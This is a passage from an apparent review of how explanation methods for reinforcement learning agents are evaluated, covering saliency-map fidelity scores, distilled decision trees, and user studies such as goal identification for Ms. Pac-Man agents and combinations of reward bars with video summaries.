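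Xiong and colleagues suggest that SARFA and Perturbation Saliency also did badly because both measure the effect on all actions, whereas PGI and PGU measure only the effect on the chosen one. TabularLIME, which also measures only the effect on the chosen action, did best. This seems right for Perturbation Saliency, but SARFA was designed to isolate the chosen action, so its poor scores need another explanation. Either way, a method can score higher by altering inputs and measuring outputs the same way the test does.

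### The test rewards maps made the same way

An earlier experiment shows how large this effect can be. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compared five saliency methods on agents for four Atari games. Its insertion test starts from a screen that is all black or random noise. The test uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map rates highest, and records the agent's output after each step. A good map makes the output rise early, so the area under the output curve is large.

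They also scored maps filled with random values. The table shows average results for Pac-Man when the output is the Q-value. Occlusion Sensitivity is a simple method that covers small squares of the screen with one colour.

| Map | Test with black | Test with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

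The map that scores best with one colour of square scores worse than random with another, and changing the test reverses the order again. Scores also vary a lot between states, and the score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2.

Huber and colleagues found that which method scores best also depends on whether the test uses the Q-value or the advantage. A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is compared with the alternatives. The advantage is the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. In three of the four games, SARFA did best on the advantage in the test with black, while Occlusion Sensitivity generally did better on the Q-value. In Pac-Man, for example, the displayed score shows how well the game is going, but the agent doesn't need it to choose a direction. Most methods highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues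 looked at did.

They had tuned the methods first, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, but still no method did well on every version of the test. They concluded that none of the methods answers the general question of which part of the screen mattered most to the agent. Each answers a narrower question that depends on how it alters the screen and which output it measures.

### Testing what people conclude from a map

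An accurate saliency map can still lead its reader to a false conclusion. Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019). In 40 of them, the original researchers used the map to propose or support an explanation of the behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

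Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them move objects and edit the score.

- In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel lights up on saliency maps, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at it. Shifting the wall sideways should then move the bright area along with the tunnel. Instead it became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right.
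- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score is often as bright as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward by varying amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up when they came close. Over 1,000 frames, brightness showed no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

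Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. Their experiments cover two games and one training algorithm. Huber and colleagues also object that a failed claim doesn't show whether the map was wrong or the person misread an accurate map. Either error would lead the developer to look for the wrong fault.

Later research has taken up both problems. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to measure how agents' attention develops, instead of relying on single striking pictures. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, try to supply the missing answer key. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 as software that gradient-based methods can run on, and it exactly reproduced a reference emulator's memory and screens for all 64 games they tested.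 Because every operation of the console is known, researchers can check whether a method finds the true cause of a pixel. So far the team has demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen and hasn't ranked any methods. A method could also pass this test on the console and still fail on a trained agent's neural network.

### Scoring a tree

For distilled trees, fidelity usually means agreement, the share of states in which the tree picks the same action as the agent:

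$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{tree}}(s)=\pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both use this formula. The result depends on which states are in $S$ and how often the agent chooses the same action. A tree that never flaps would have about 91% agreement with the Flappy Bird agent.

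A less accurate tree can earn a higher return. In the corridor, the accurate tree collects 1 or 10 depending on the start, 7.75 on average. A tree that always goes right agrees with the agent in only three of the four cells and misses the fault, but it collects 10 every time. On Ms. Pac-Man in the SILVER experiments, a decision tree also outperformed the agent it had been trained to imitate. A tree that plays better than the agent must act differently somewhere, so its higher return is a reason to use it in the agent's place but also shows that it doesn't describe the agent exactly.

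The third usual measure is size, which researchers often count in nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that a reader doesn't use every node to follow a decision. In a full tree ten levels deep, one decision uses only ten of the 1,023 tests. They propose measuring the time a computer takes to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it.

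To compare trees, linear formulas and small neural networks, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out, and ran all the programs on the same kind of processor. They drew the policies from a collection of about 40,000 distilled ones. Before the rewriting, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score whatever their size. Afterwards, the scores broadly matched what earlier user studies had found. No kind of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

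Kohler and colleagues built a common scale for readable policies using computing time, which is only a rough guide to human effort. The scale can't include a saliency map or a set of video clips, because neither is a program that chooses actions.

None of these numbers can be compared directly with PGI, because agreement is a share of states, return is in points and size is in nodes or bytes, while PGI is in the units of one network's output. AUM and agreement are both shares of states in which two actions match, but AUM compares a network's choices with and without some of its inputs, while agreement compares the network's choices with those of a different policy that has all the inputs. A developer therefore can't conclude from an AUM of 0.69 and an agreement of 69% that the two explanations are equally good.

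### Why the scores are still useful

Automatic scores are still useful despite these problems, because they take little compute and other teams can repeat them exactly. On the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while TabularLIME and GradientSHAP took around ten seconds.

The scores can also expose errors that people can't find by looking at the maps. Huber and colleagues scrambled the learned weights in each agent's network, one layer after another, beginning with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should change a great deal under this test. The maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Basing the maps on only the chosen action, instead of all actions, largely fixed this.

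User studies have the opposite weakness. Huber and colleagues warn that these studies may only measure how convincing a map looks, and Xiong and colleagues note that people tend to favour simple explanations. Adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable carries the same risk, and a reader who trusts a convincing but wrong explanation is worse off than one who has no explanation.

Feature importances can also help in practice. NetEase's engineers had a bot in the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP showed that the main factor against using the skill after the first attack was an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface and fixed it, and the bot learned the expert sequence. This is one success chosen by the method's inventors, with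 no comparison to what the engineers would have found without it. Still, a fidelity score can't measure this sort of benefit.

### How far the scores reach

Fidelity scores can rank feature-importance methods against each other if everyone agrees on how to alter the input and which output to measure. They can also rank readable policies against each other. Papers on other types of explanation define fidelity in their own ways. For a graph that shows which agents in a team influence one another, *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) measures how much the prediction changes when the highlighted part of the graph is removed, and subtracts how much it changes when only that part is kept. *xSRL* (2024), which explains an agent with a graph of its behaviour, reports fidelity separately for actions, for the choice between policies and for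 two kinds of Q-value. Its best agreement on actions was 63.4%, which fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* uses an activation rate to measure how well its logic rules match the agent's behaviour.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a removal test that is the closest thing to a general fidelity score. Researchers remove the pixels, states or pieces of training data that an explanation marks as critical, then measure how much reward the agent loses. A larger loss indicates a better explanation. Because the test measures lost reward for every type of explanation, it could in principle score a saliency map and a set of clips on one scale.

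The survey adds that methods should remove the same number of items, but this doesn't work across types of explanation because there is no agreed way to decide how many pixels equal one moment of play. An evaluator could let the map remove 1% of every screen and the clips remove 1% of the moments, but 5% would be just as defensible, and the choice may decide which method scores higher. Like the masking test, this test can't be applied to a reward-decomposition chart.

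## What happens when people use different explanations for the same task?

Evaluators can compare explanation methods by testing people on the same task, which avoids having to convert pixels into moments of play. They choose one question with a checkable answer, give different explanations to comparable readers, and count the correct answers.

Researchers rarely have people use different explanations for the same task. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 edition of the survey by Milani and colleagues, in which 16 of 74 papers (22%) had user studies, about the same share as in the 2022 edition. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who recruit people commonly ask them to rate explanations, for example on how comprehensible they seemed, instead of testing what people can do with them.

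### Questions with a checkable answer

Gyevnar and Towers drew up a list of tasks that researchers can score objectively. They illustrate it with a small grid world in which a trained soldier defends a villager against skeletons. Four of the tasks suit debugging:

- Next action: the reader predicts what the soldier will do next, for example go north. The evaluator only has to run the agent to get the answer. People can sometimes guess it, though, and an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so understanding one of them may not explain much.
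- Goal: the reader picks the soldier's overall goal from a list, such as protecting the villager, killing skeletons or dying as soon as possible. The evaluator trains a separate agent for each goal by changing the reward, so she knows the right answer from the start.
- Sub-goal: the reader says what the soldier will try to achieve over the next few actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Developers often want to know this, but someone may have to label the answers by hand.
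- Counterfactual change: the reader says what change in the situation would make the soldier act differently. Moving the villager three tiles closer, for instance, gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. The evaluator can check an answer by running the agent in the changed situation, but finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing.

When people and agents work together, evaluators can record the team's score and count conflicts, such as teammates blocking each other or going for the same job. The score is easy to measure, but a team may do well without any explanation. Conflicts are hard to measure. Evaluators can also time the readers in any of these tasks.

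The table below shows which kinds of explanation each task favours.

| Task | Artefacts it favours | Artefacts that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Anything that covers the current decision | A text that names the action, a tree, a decomposition chart whose bars the reader can add up |
| Goal | Clips and forecasts of future reward | A decomposition chart with the names of the rewards on its bars |
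| Sub-goal | Clips of the next few seconds | Messages from an agent that picks named subtasks |
| Counterfactual change | Trees, because a reader can run them on the changed state | Counterfactual explanations |
| Team score, conflicts | Short messages during play | None |
| Time taken | Short artefacts | None |

An explanation that gives away the answer may still be useful, since a developer who wants to know the agent's next action can read it from a decision tree. But a test that asks people for that action then measures only whether they can read the explanation.

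An evaluator also learns little from a method's score on one task about faults that don't change that task's correct answers. The corridor agent with the mistaken discount has the same reward function as a correctly trained one, so the goal task would have the same right answer for both. The next-action task would reveal the fault, but only if the evaluator asked about cell A.

### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

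Towers and colleagues ran the goal task with real people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue, and for a short time the player can eat them too. All four agents had the same learning algorithm and 10 million steps of training, but different rewards:

- Eat Dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts: +1 for each pill and +1 for each blue ghost.
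- Survive: +0.5 for each step without losing a life.
- Lose a Life: −0.5 for each step alive, so the best thing the agent can do is die quickly.

They included Lose a Life because a developer also needs to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

Participants saw four kinds of explanation. The first was a clip of what the agent did after a similar screen during training, which Towers and colleagues call a Dataset Similarity Explanation. The second, TRD Summarisation, used text and a figure to show the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. The third, Optimal Action Description, was a plain description of what the agent would do next. The fourth was a saliency map from SARFA.

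The participants were 100 native English speakers in North America or the UK, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid £5 each. The median participant finished in about 14 minutes. For each method, participants answered four questions by choosing one of the four goals, and rated their confidence in each answer. Combining 20 screens with the four agents gave 80 questions per method. Five people answered each question, for a total of 400 answers per method.

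The last row of this table shows what 100 people would be expected to achieve by guessing.

| Explanation | Format | Correct answers | People with at least one right | People with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar play | Video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | Text and figure | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next-action text | Text | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA saliency map | Image | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
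| Guessing | | 25% | 68 | 5 |

People who saw the clip did far better than chance, but they still got nearly half the answers wrong. People who saw the saliency map did about as well as guessers in every column.

Accuracy varied widely between the goals, which the averages don't show. Participants who saw the clip recognised Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts 69.3% of the time but Eat Dots only 40.5%. For the Eat Dots agent, they chose the pills-and-ghosts goal slightly more often than the right answer, which is understandable because an agent that eats everything in its path will eat some pills too.

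Most of the reward forecast's lead over guessing came from Lose a Life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. Lose a Life is the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign alone. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out which pattern of positive rewards fitted dots, pills or staying alive, and most couldn't. The forecast's score might have been very different if none of the goals, or several of them, had negative rewards.

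The next-action text also did well on one goal, Survive, at 46.5%, likely because participants tended to choose that goal. Out of 400 choices, they picked Survive 144 times, Eat Dots 111 times, Lose a Life 86 times, and pills and ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to do something sensible, though they say this needs more research.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Participants most often took the Eat Dots agent for one that hunts pills and ghosts, the pills-and-ghosts agent for one that tries to survive, and the Survive agent for one that hunts pills and ghosts. For the Lose a Life agent, 37 answers out of 100 were Eat Dots, and the next most popular option got 25. Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map works only if the parts of the screen that people think matter for a goal are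 the parts the network relies on. Otherwise, people will consistently infer the wrong goal from an accurate map.

That explanation is plausible, and it fits the false conclusions that Atrey and colleagues traced to saliency maps. But the pattern is weak evidence for it, because with three wrong options for each right one, random guessing would make a wrong answer the most popular for all four agents about a third of the time ($0.75^4\approx0.32$). The results show that these maps gave readers no useful information about the goal, but it is less certain that the maps systematically misled them.

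SARFA and the next-action text were also at a disadvantage because both explain a single action, while the question was about the agent's goal. If the question had been about the next action, the text would have scored close to 100%.

How long people took made little difference to their accuracy. Participants who spent longer overall were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Towers and colleagues compared the times for right and wrong answers and found a significant difference only for the next-action text, where right answers took longer. They suggest that people who paused to imagine how the action might serve each goal did better. However, they ran four such tests at the 5% level, which gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

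### Ratings as the common scale

Self-report ratings would be easier to collect than accuracy as a common scale, because any reader can rate any artefact from 1 to 5 and nobody has to train four agents first. Towers and colleagues collected both, which makes it possible to check whether ratings would have led to the same conclusions. After each method's four questions, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well they understood the explanation.

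| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar play | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

A developer who went by the ratings would choose the clip, whose viewers also answered most accurately. The ratings don't match accuracy for the other explanations. The reward forecast ranked second in accuracy but last on all three ratings. The next-action text ranked second on all three ratings, and its readers rated their understanding almost as high as the clip's viewers did (3.50 against 3.56), but they got about half as many answers right.

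The forecast is the most technical of the four explanations because readers need to know what a reward is. Most reinforcement learning developers would find it easier than members of the public do, so its accuracy and ratings might be higher with expert readers.

Participants' confidence in a single answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right, except with the clip. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were right. With the saliency map, they were confident 188 times and right 24% of the time, no better than guessing. With the clip, accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones (leaving out the five answers marked "very unconfident", four of which were right). People seem to be able to tell when they are right only if the explanation gives them useful information for the task.

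Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on self-reports to judge whether people can act on an explanation. They say two earlier studies also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident. Both studies used agents trained on different rewards. One examined counterfactual images, and the other combined local and global explanations.

People's ratings of explanations sometimes agree with how well they perform. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people read explanations of a search-and-rescue team and answered questions about when tasks would happen and why some failed. The new explanations improved both performance and ratings, and the study included attention checks, timing and bonus payments. But a researcher who has only ratings can't tell whether they agree with performance.

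Many researchers still rely on people's ratings of explanations. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two sides build units and fight. It draws causal graphs from recorded games, with arrows that show, for example, that more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units. Eight people with over seven years' experience of strategy games rated the graphs from 1 to 5. The average ratings ran from 3.75, for whether the graph of the whole game contained enough information, to 4.75, for whether the graphs of single situations were consistent with the agent's strategy.

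These ratings are hard to interpret because the experts didn't rate any other explanation on the same questions. A 4.5 could be a good score, or it could be what polite volunteers would give almost any explanation. In the goal study, people rated the next-action text 3.50 for understanding even though they scored barely above chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the experts objectively by asking them to predict what would happen after a few more steps. The experts answered eight out of eight questions correctly with the causal graphs and four out of eight without them. If the graphs made no difference, all four mistakes would occur without the graphs about one time in 26. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the study exploratory. Without the graphs, the experts had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states, but with the graphs they couldn't look back, so two things changed at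 once. One published question asks which type of the agent's own units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The graph has arrows between exactly those quantities, so it nearly gives away the answer.

The interviews were arguably more useful than the ratings. One expert saw arrows showing that two types of unit each reduce the other, and took this for a contradiction. After the experimenter explained, the expert understood that the agent was trading one type off against the other. The same expert pointed out that the graph of the whole game doesn't show how strong its arrows are, which may help explain its lower ratings. Developers can act on comments like these, whereas an accuracy score would only show that something was wrong.

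Gyevnar and Towers note that ratings also show which explanations people prefer and may be willing to adopt, and an accurate explanation does no good if nobody wants to use it. Researchers who measure accuracy as well can use ratings to detect false confidence. Gyevnar and Towers caution, however, that ratings may depend more than objective measures do on who the participants are and how the questions are worded.

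### Weaknesses of the goal study

Towers and colleagues list several problems with their design. Each person answered only four questions per method, so one wrong answer moved their score by 25 points. Some participants wrote that the instructions or explanations confused them. The survey checked comprehension at the start and before each method but included no later attention checks, so some people may have clicked through without reading.

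The agents were also imperfect and sometimes made moves that looked poor to a person who knew their goal. If the Survive agent blunders into a ghost, a clip of this looks like the Lose a Life agent succeeding. A reader who picks Lose a Life has then described the clip quite well but is scored as wrong. More training would reduce this problem but not remove it, since developers mostly need explanations for agents that do something they shouldn't.

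Towers and colleagues had a stake in the result, which they don't list as a limitation. Towers had helped to develop the clip method and the reward forecast, and the next-action text comes from his paper with Gyevnar. SARFA, which came last, is the only method by another team. They also chose all four goals to produce visibly different behaviour, which suits video. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they have published the agents, the code and the anonymised answers for others to check, but another team might have compared different methods.

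The study had no group that answered without an explanation, but this matters less for the average accuracy than one might expect. Each screen appeared equally often with each of the four agents, so people couldn't identify the agent from the screen alone. Without an explanation, they would score 25% on average, even if they chose one goal more often than the others.

A habit of choosing one goal does affect accuracy for individual goals. If readers of the next-action text had chosen Survive 36% of the time regardless of the agent, they would have been right about the Survive agent 36% of the time without learning anything. That would account for roughly half the gap between 25% and the 46.5% they achieved. A group without explanations would have shown how strong this habit is.

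The best method in the study shows people a video of the agent playing from a similar screen. A more useful comparison would be with a random clip of the agent, which a developer can record without any explanation method. If the random clip also led to 53% accuracy, searching for a similar screen would not have improved accuracy.

### Comparing against no explanation

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation group in every study, and some researchers include one. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), 81 people predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after the participant had answered, so that the prediction was always wrong.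 The same shape stayed dangerous for the next two rounds, which were the ones that counted.

After each round, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a heat map of the highest Q-value in each cell, and a third saw the average Q-value along each of the two routes. The fourth group read a one-sentence experiential explanation that the other route passes near the dangerous blue shapes and that the agent's own route feels safer. To generate these explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues train an extra network for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source influences the agent in each state.

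| Group | People with both predictions right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 | 66.7% |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 | 63.2% |
| No explanation | 11 of 20 | 55.0% |

Someone who guessed would get both right 25% of the time. The group without explanations did so 55% of the time, because they learned from the right answers. The heat map made hardly any difference compared with no explanation, but it would have seemed to more than double people's accuracy if Alabdulkarim and colleagues had compared it with guessing.

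Only the difference between the experiential explanation and no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential explanation also nearly gave away the answer, since it identified the dangerous shape and readers only had to remember it in the next two rounds. That may be what a user needs, but it makes the comparison with a heat map of numbers somewhat uneven.

Participants also explained their choices in writing. In the experiential group, 71% used the kind of information their explanation contained, compared with 28% of those given average Q-values and 21% of those given the heat map. Many of the rest relied on what they had seen the agent do before, as did the group with no explanation. When people ignore an explanation, their accuracy reflects what they learned from watching the agent. The ratings broadly matched accuracy in this study. For understandability, the experiential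 explanation was rated 4.38, the Q-values 3.28 and the heat map 3.00.

A control group can also show that explanations may hinder people. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tests this in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game where a person and an agent make and serve soup together in a cramped kitchen. The agent has a manager network that picks one of twelve subtasks, such as placing an onion in the pot, and a worker network that carries it out. The game turned the manager's choice into a short message, for instance that the agent was going to serve the soup.

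In a pilot test, messages at every step overwhelmed people, so Fernandes and Sardinha sent them only at useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and at most one every six seconds. One group of 14 people read the messages at the bottom of the screen, a group of 10 heard them spoken, and a control group of 14 got none. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

The control group scored 125 on average and the two groups with explanations together scored 114, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.136). From the published averages and spreads, a rough 95% interval for the effect of explanations runs from 25 points worse to 4 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for players like these, but a small benefit, no effect and real harm all remain possible. Fernandes and Sardinha say the study was too small to detect medium-sized effects. Most participants were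 also experienced gamers, who may have worked out how to cooperate with the agent without its messages.

Fernandes and Sardinha put more weight on how fast people improved, which was 9.3 points per session with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.087). They suggest that explanations help people adapt to the agent. But combining these rates with the average scores implies that the group with explanations went from about 100 points to about 128, while the control group went from about 118 to 132. On these figures, people with explanations improved faster because they started further behind, and after four sessions they had nearly caught up. In a longer experiment, they might overtake the control group, or both groups might level off at the same score.

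The clearest result was that people who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent lower (3.23 out of 7) than those who read them (4.26) or the control group (4.65). This difference remained significant after correction for the 13 scales in the questionnaires. Fernandes and Sardinha think the reason is that the manager picks a new subtask at every step and has no lasting plan, so the agent could announce one thing and then do another. Participants could overlook this in the text, which some didn't notice until late in the experiment, but not in the audio. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, may also have played a part.

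An earlier Minecraft study, which Fernandes and Sardinha set out to extend, found that people rated agents with explanations more highly whether or not their performance improved. Spoken messages had the opposite effect, making people feel they were working with an unreliable partner even though the audio group scored 116 on average and the text group 113. An evaluator who looked only at the team's score would have missed this.

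## Do different kinds of explanation help more together than alone?

A developer can combine explanation methods. For example, she may learn more from watching clips of an agent and reading its reward chart than from doing either alone.

The corridor agent with the mistaken discount of 0.3 shows how two explanations could help more together than alone. The second HIGHLIGHTS clip shows the agent walking from cell C to the treasure worth 10, and nothing looks wrong. The reward chart for cell C has a bar of 3.00 for that treasure, which could mean that a trapdoor ends about 70% of the runs on the way. A developer who has both can see the agent collect 10 two moves after its predicted reward was only 3, so she has a good reason to suspect the discount. Other pairs overlap. For example, the tree already shows which way the agent goes from cell A, so the chart adds nothing to that question.

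### The two-by-two design

Researchers can test a pair of explanations, A and B, by giving four groups of people the same task. One group gets neither explanation, one gets only A, one gets only B, and one gets both. Suppose the average accuracies are $m_0=0.25$ with neither, $m_A=0.45$ with only A, $m_B=0.35$ with only B, and $m_{AB}=0.60$ with both.

The main effect of A is the average improvement it brings, counting readers without B and readers with B equally:

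$$\text{main effect of }A=\tfrac12\left[(m_A-m_0)+(m_{AB}-m_B)\right]=\tfrac12(0.20+0.25)=0.225$$

The interaction is the difference between those two improvements:

$$\text{interaction}=(m_{AB}-m_B)-(m_A-m_0)=0.25-0.20=0.05$$

An interaction of zero means that the gains from the two explanations add up. If it is positive, each explanation helps more when the reader also has the other. If it is negative, the two may overlap or confuse the reader, or the task may be so easy with one explanation that the other can add little.

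Because this design tests readers' performance, it works for explanations as different as a map and a bar chart. The evaluator also learns whether B is worth adding for someone who already has A, which she can't learn by only comparing A with B.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely, however. With equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so an evaluator needs four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect.

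### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study of this kind with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, the agent attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted its choice, then saw its action and their group's explanation. The control group saw only the action and its effect on the game.

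The reward bars covered six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. The saliency maps showed how much the agent's estimates depended on properties such as an object's health. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric.

In Anderson and colleagues' study, the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), and the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Anderson and colleagues conclude that participants needed both explanations to improve significantly over the control group. But they didn't test the interaction between the two, and a significant improvement over the control group doesn't show that both explanations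 together work better than reward bars alone.

The descriptions show more clearly what each explanation contributed. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent was "paranoid" had also seen them. The agent predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies, because the training algorithm had included its random exploratory moves in the estimates.

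The maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen them. But about half of all participants had maps, so 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

### Adding an explanation to clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, varied which moments of play they showed and whether they added a saliency map. They recruited 133 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them five clips of each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the ordinary score, another only from eating power pills, and the third from the ordinary score with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

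Half the participants saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and the rest saw clips chosen at random from the agent's play. About half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the clips. Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

On the object task, replacing random clips with HIGHLIGHTS clips raised the average score from 1.5 to 2.5 without maps (p = 0.008) and from 0.73 to 2.55 with them (p < 0.001). Adding maps made almost no difference to the HIGHLIGHTS score but roughly halved the score for random clips. Huber and colleagues had predicted an improvement, and their test for one with random clips gave p = 0.965. If that test was one-sided, as it appears to have been, a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

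The maps did better on the choice between agents. With random clips, they raised accuracy from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062; chance is 50%). With HIGHLIGHTS clips, accuracy was about 70% with or without maps. On this task, maps may therefore help only when the clips are badly chosen.

Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some people in the pilot studies misread them. They thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many areas, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important. The 19 people with AI training seemed to benefit more, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

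Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with reward bars. They analysed answers from 127 people about agents driving on a simulated highway and from 159 people about Ms. Pac-Man agents. For each pair of reward types, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it prioritised neither.

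Reward bars improved accuracy in both environments, whether the clips were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Without reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). When participants already had reward bars, using HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips made no significant difference overall in either environment.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well, because participants had to compare the reward types that the bars show. However, participants with bars saw still images while the other groups saw videos, so the study can't separate the benefit of the bars from the disadvantage of losing the motion.

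The bars themselves may also be inaccurate, because Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, an algorithm whose component Q-values Juozapaitis and colleagues found to be far off in their small grid. The bars still add up to the Q-values the agent uses to choose its actions, so they can show its preferences even if they predict reward poorly.

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) brings these two studies together with a third, on counterfactual explanations. Huber concludes that explanations built into the agent, such as reward bars, outperformed those added after training, such as saliency maps. The results fit this conclusion, but the saliency map and reward bar studies differed in their questions and formats, so the kind of explanation may not be the only reason for the gap.

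### Showing the road not taken

Reward bars show what the agent expects from an action but not what the action leads to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method for showing those outcomes. In a given state, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for seven steps. The viewer watches a video of the agent's real path with the alternative path drawn over it as a red rectangle.

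COViz can also choose which states to show. It compares the agent's estimate of the value $V$ at the end of the real path $p$ and the alternative path $q$, each $k$ steps after state $s_i$:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Amitai and colleagues first chose states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In the states this produced, the agent returned to its original path right after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same. The corridor agent would also return to its path if forced left from cell D.

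The researchers trained three highway agents with different preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation for all three agents. After they excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 115 participants remained. The control group watched only a summary of the agents' behaviour.

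| Group | People | Correct answers about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 27 | 31% |
| COViz | 30 | 42% |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% |
| COViz and reward bars | 27 | 64% |

In the first study, the group that saw both COViz and reward bars did significantly better than each of the other groups, and the difference between COViz and reward bars alone wasn't significant. In the second study, 49 people used all three explanations, each with a different agent, and scored 40% with COViz, 48% with reward bars and 63% with both. The combination always came last, so practice may have raised its score, but that can't explain the result of the first study.

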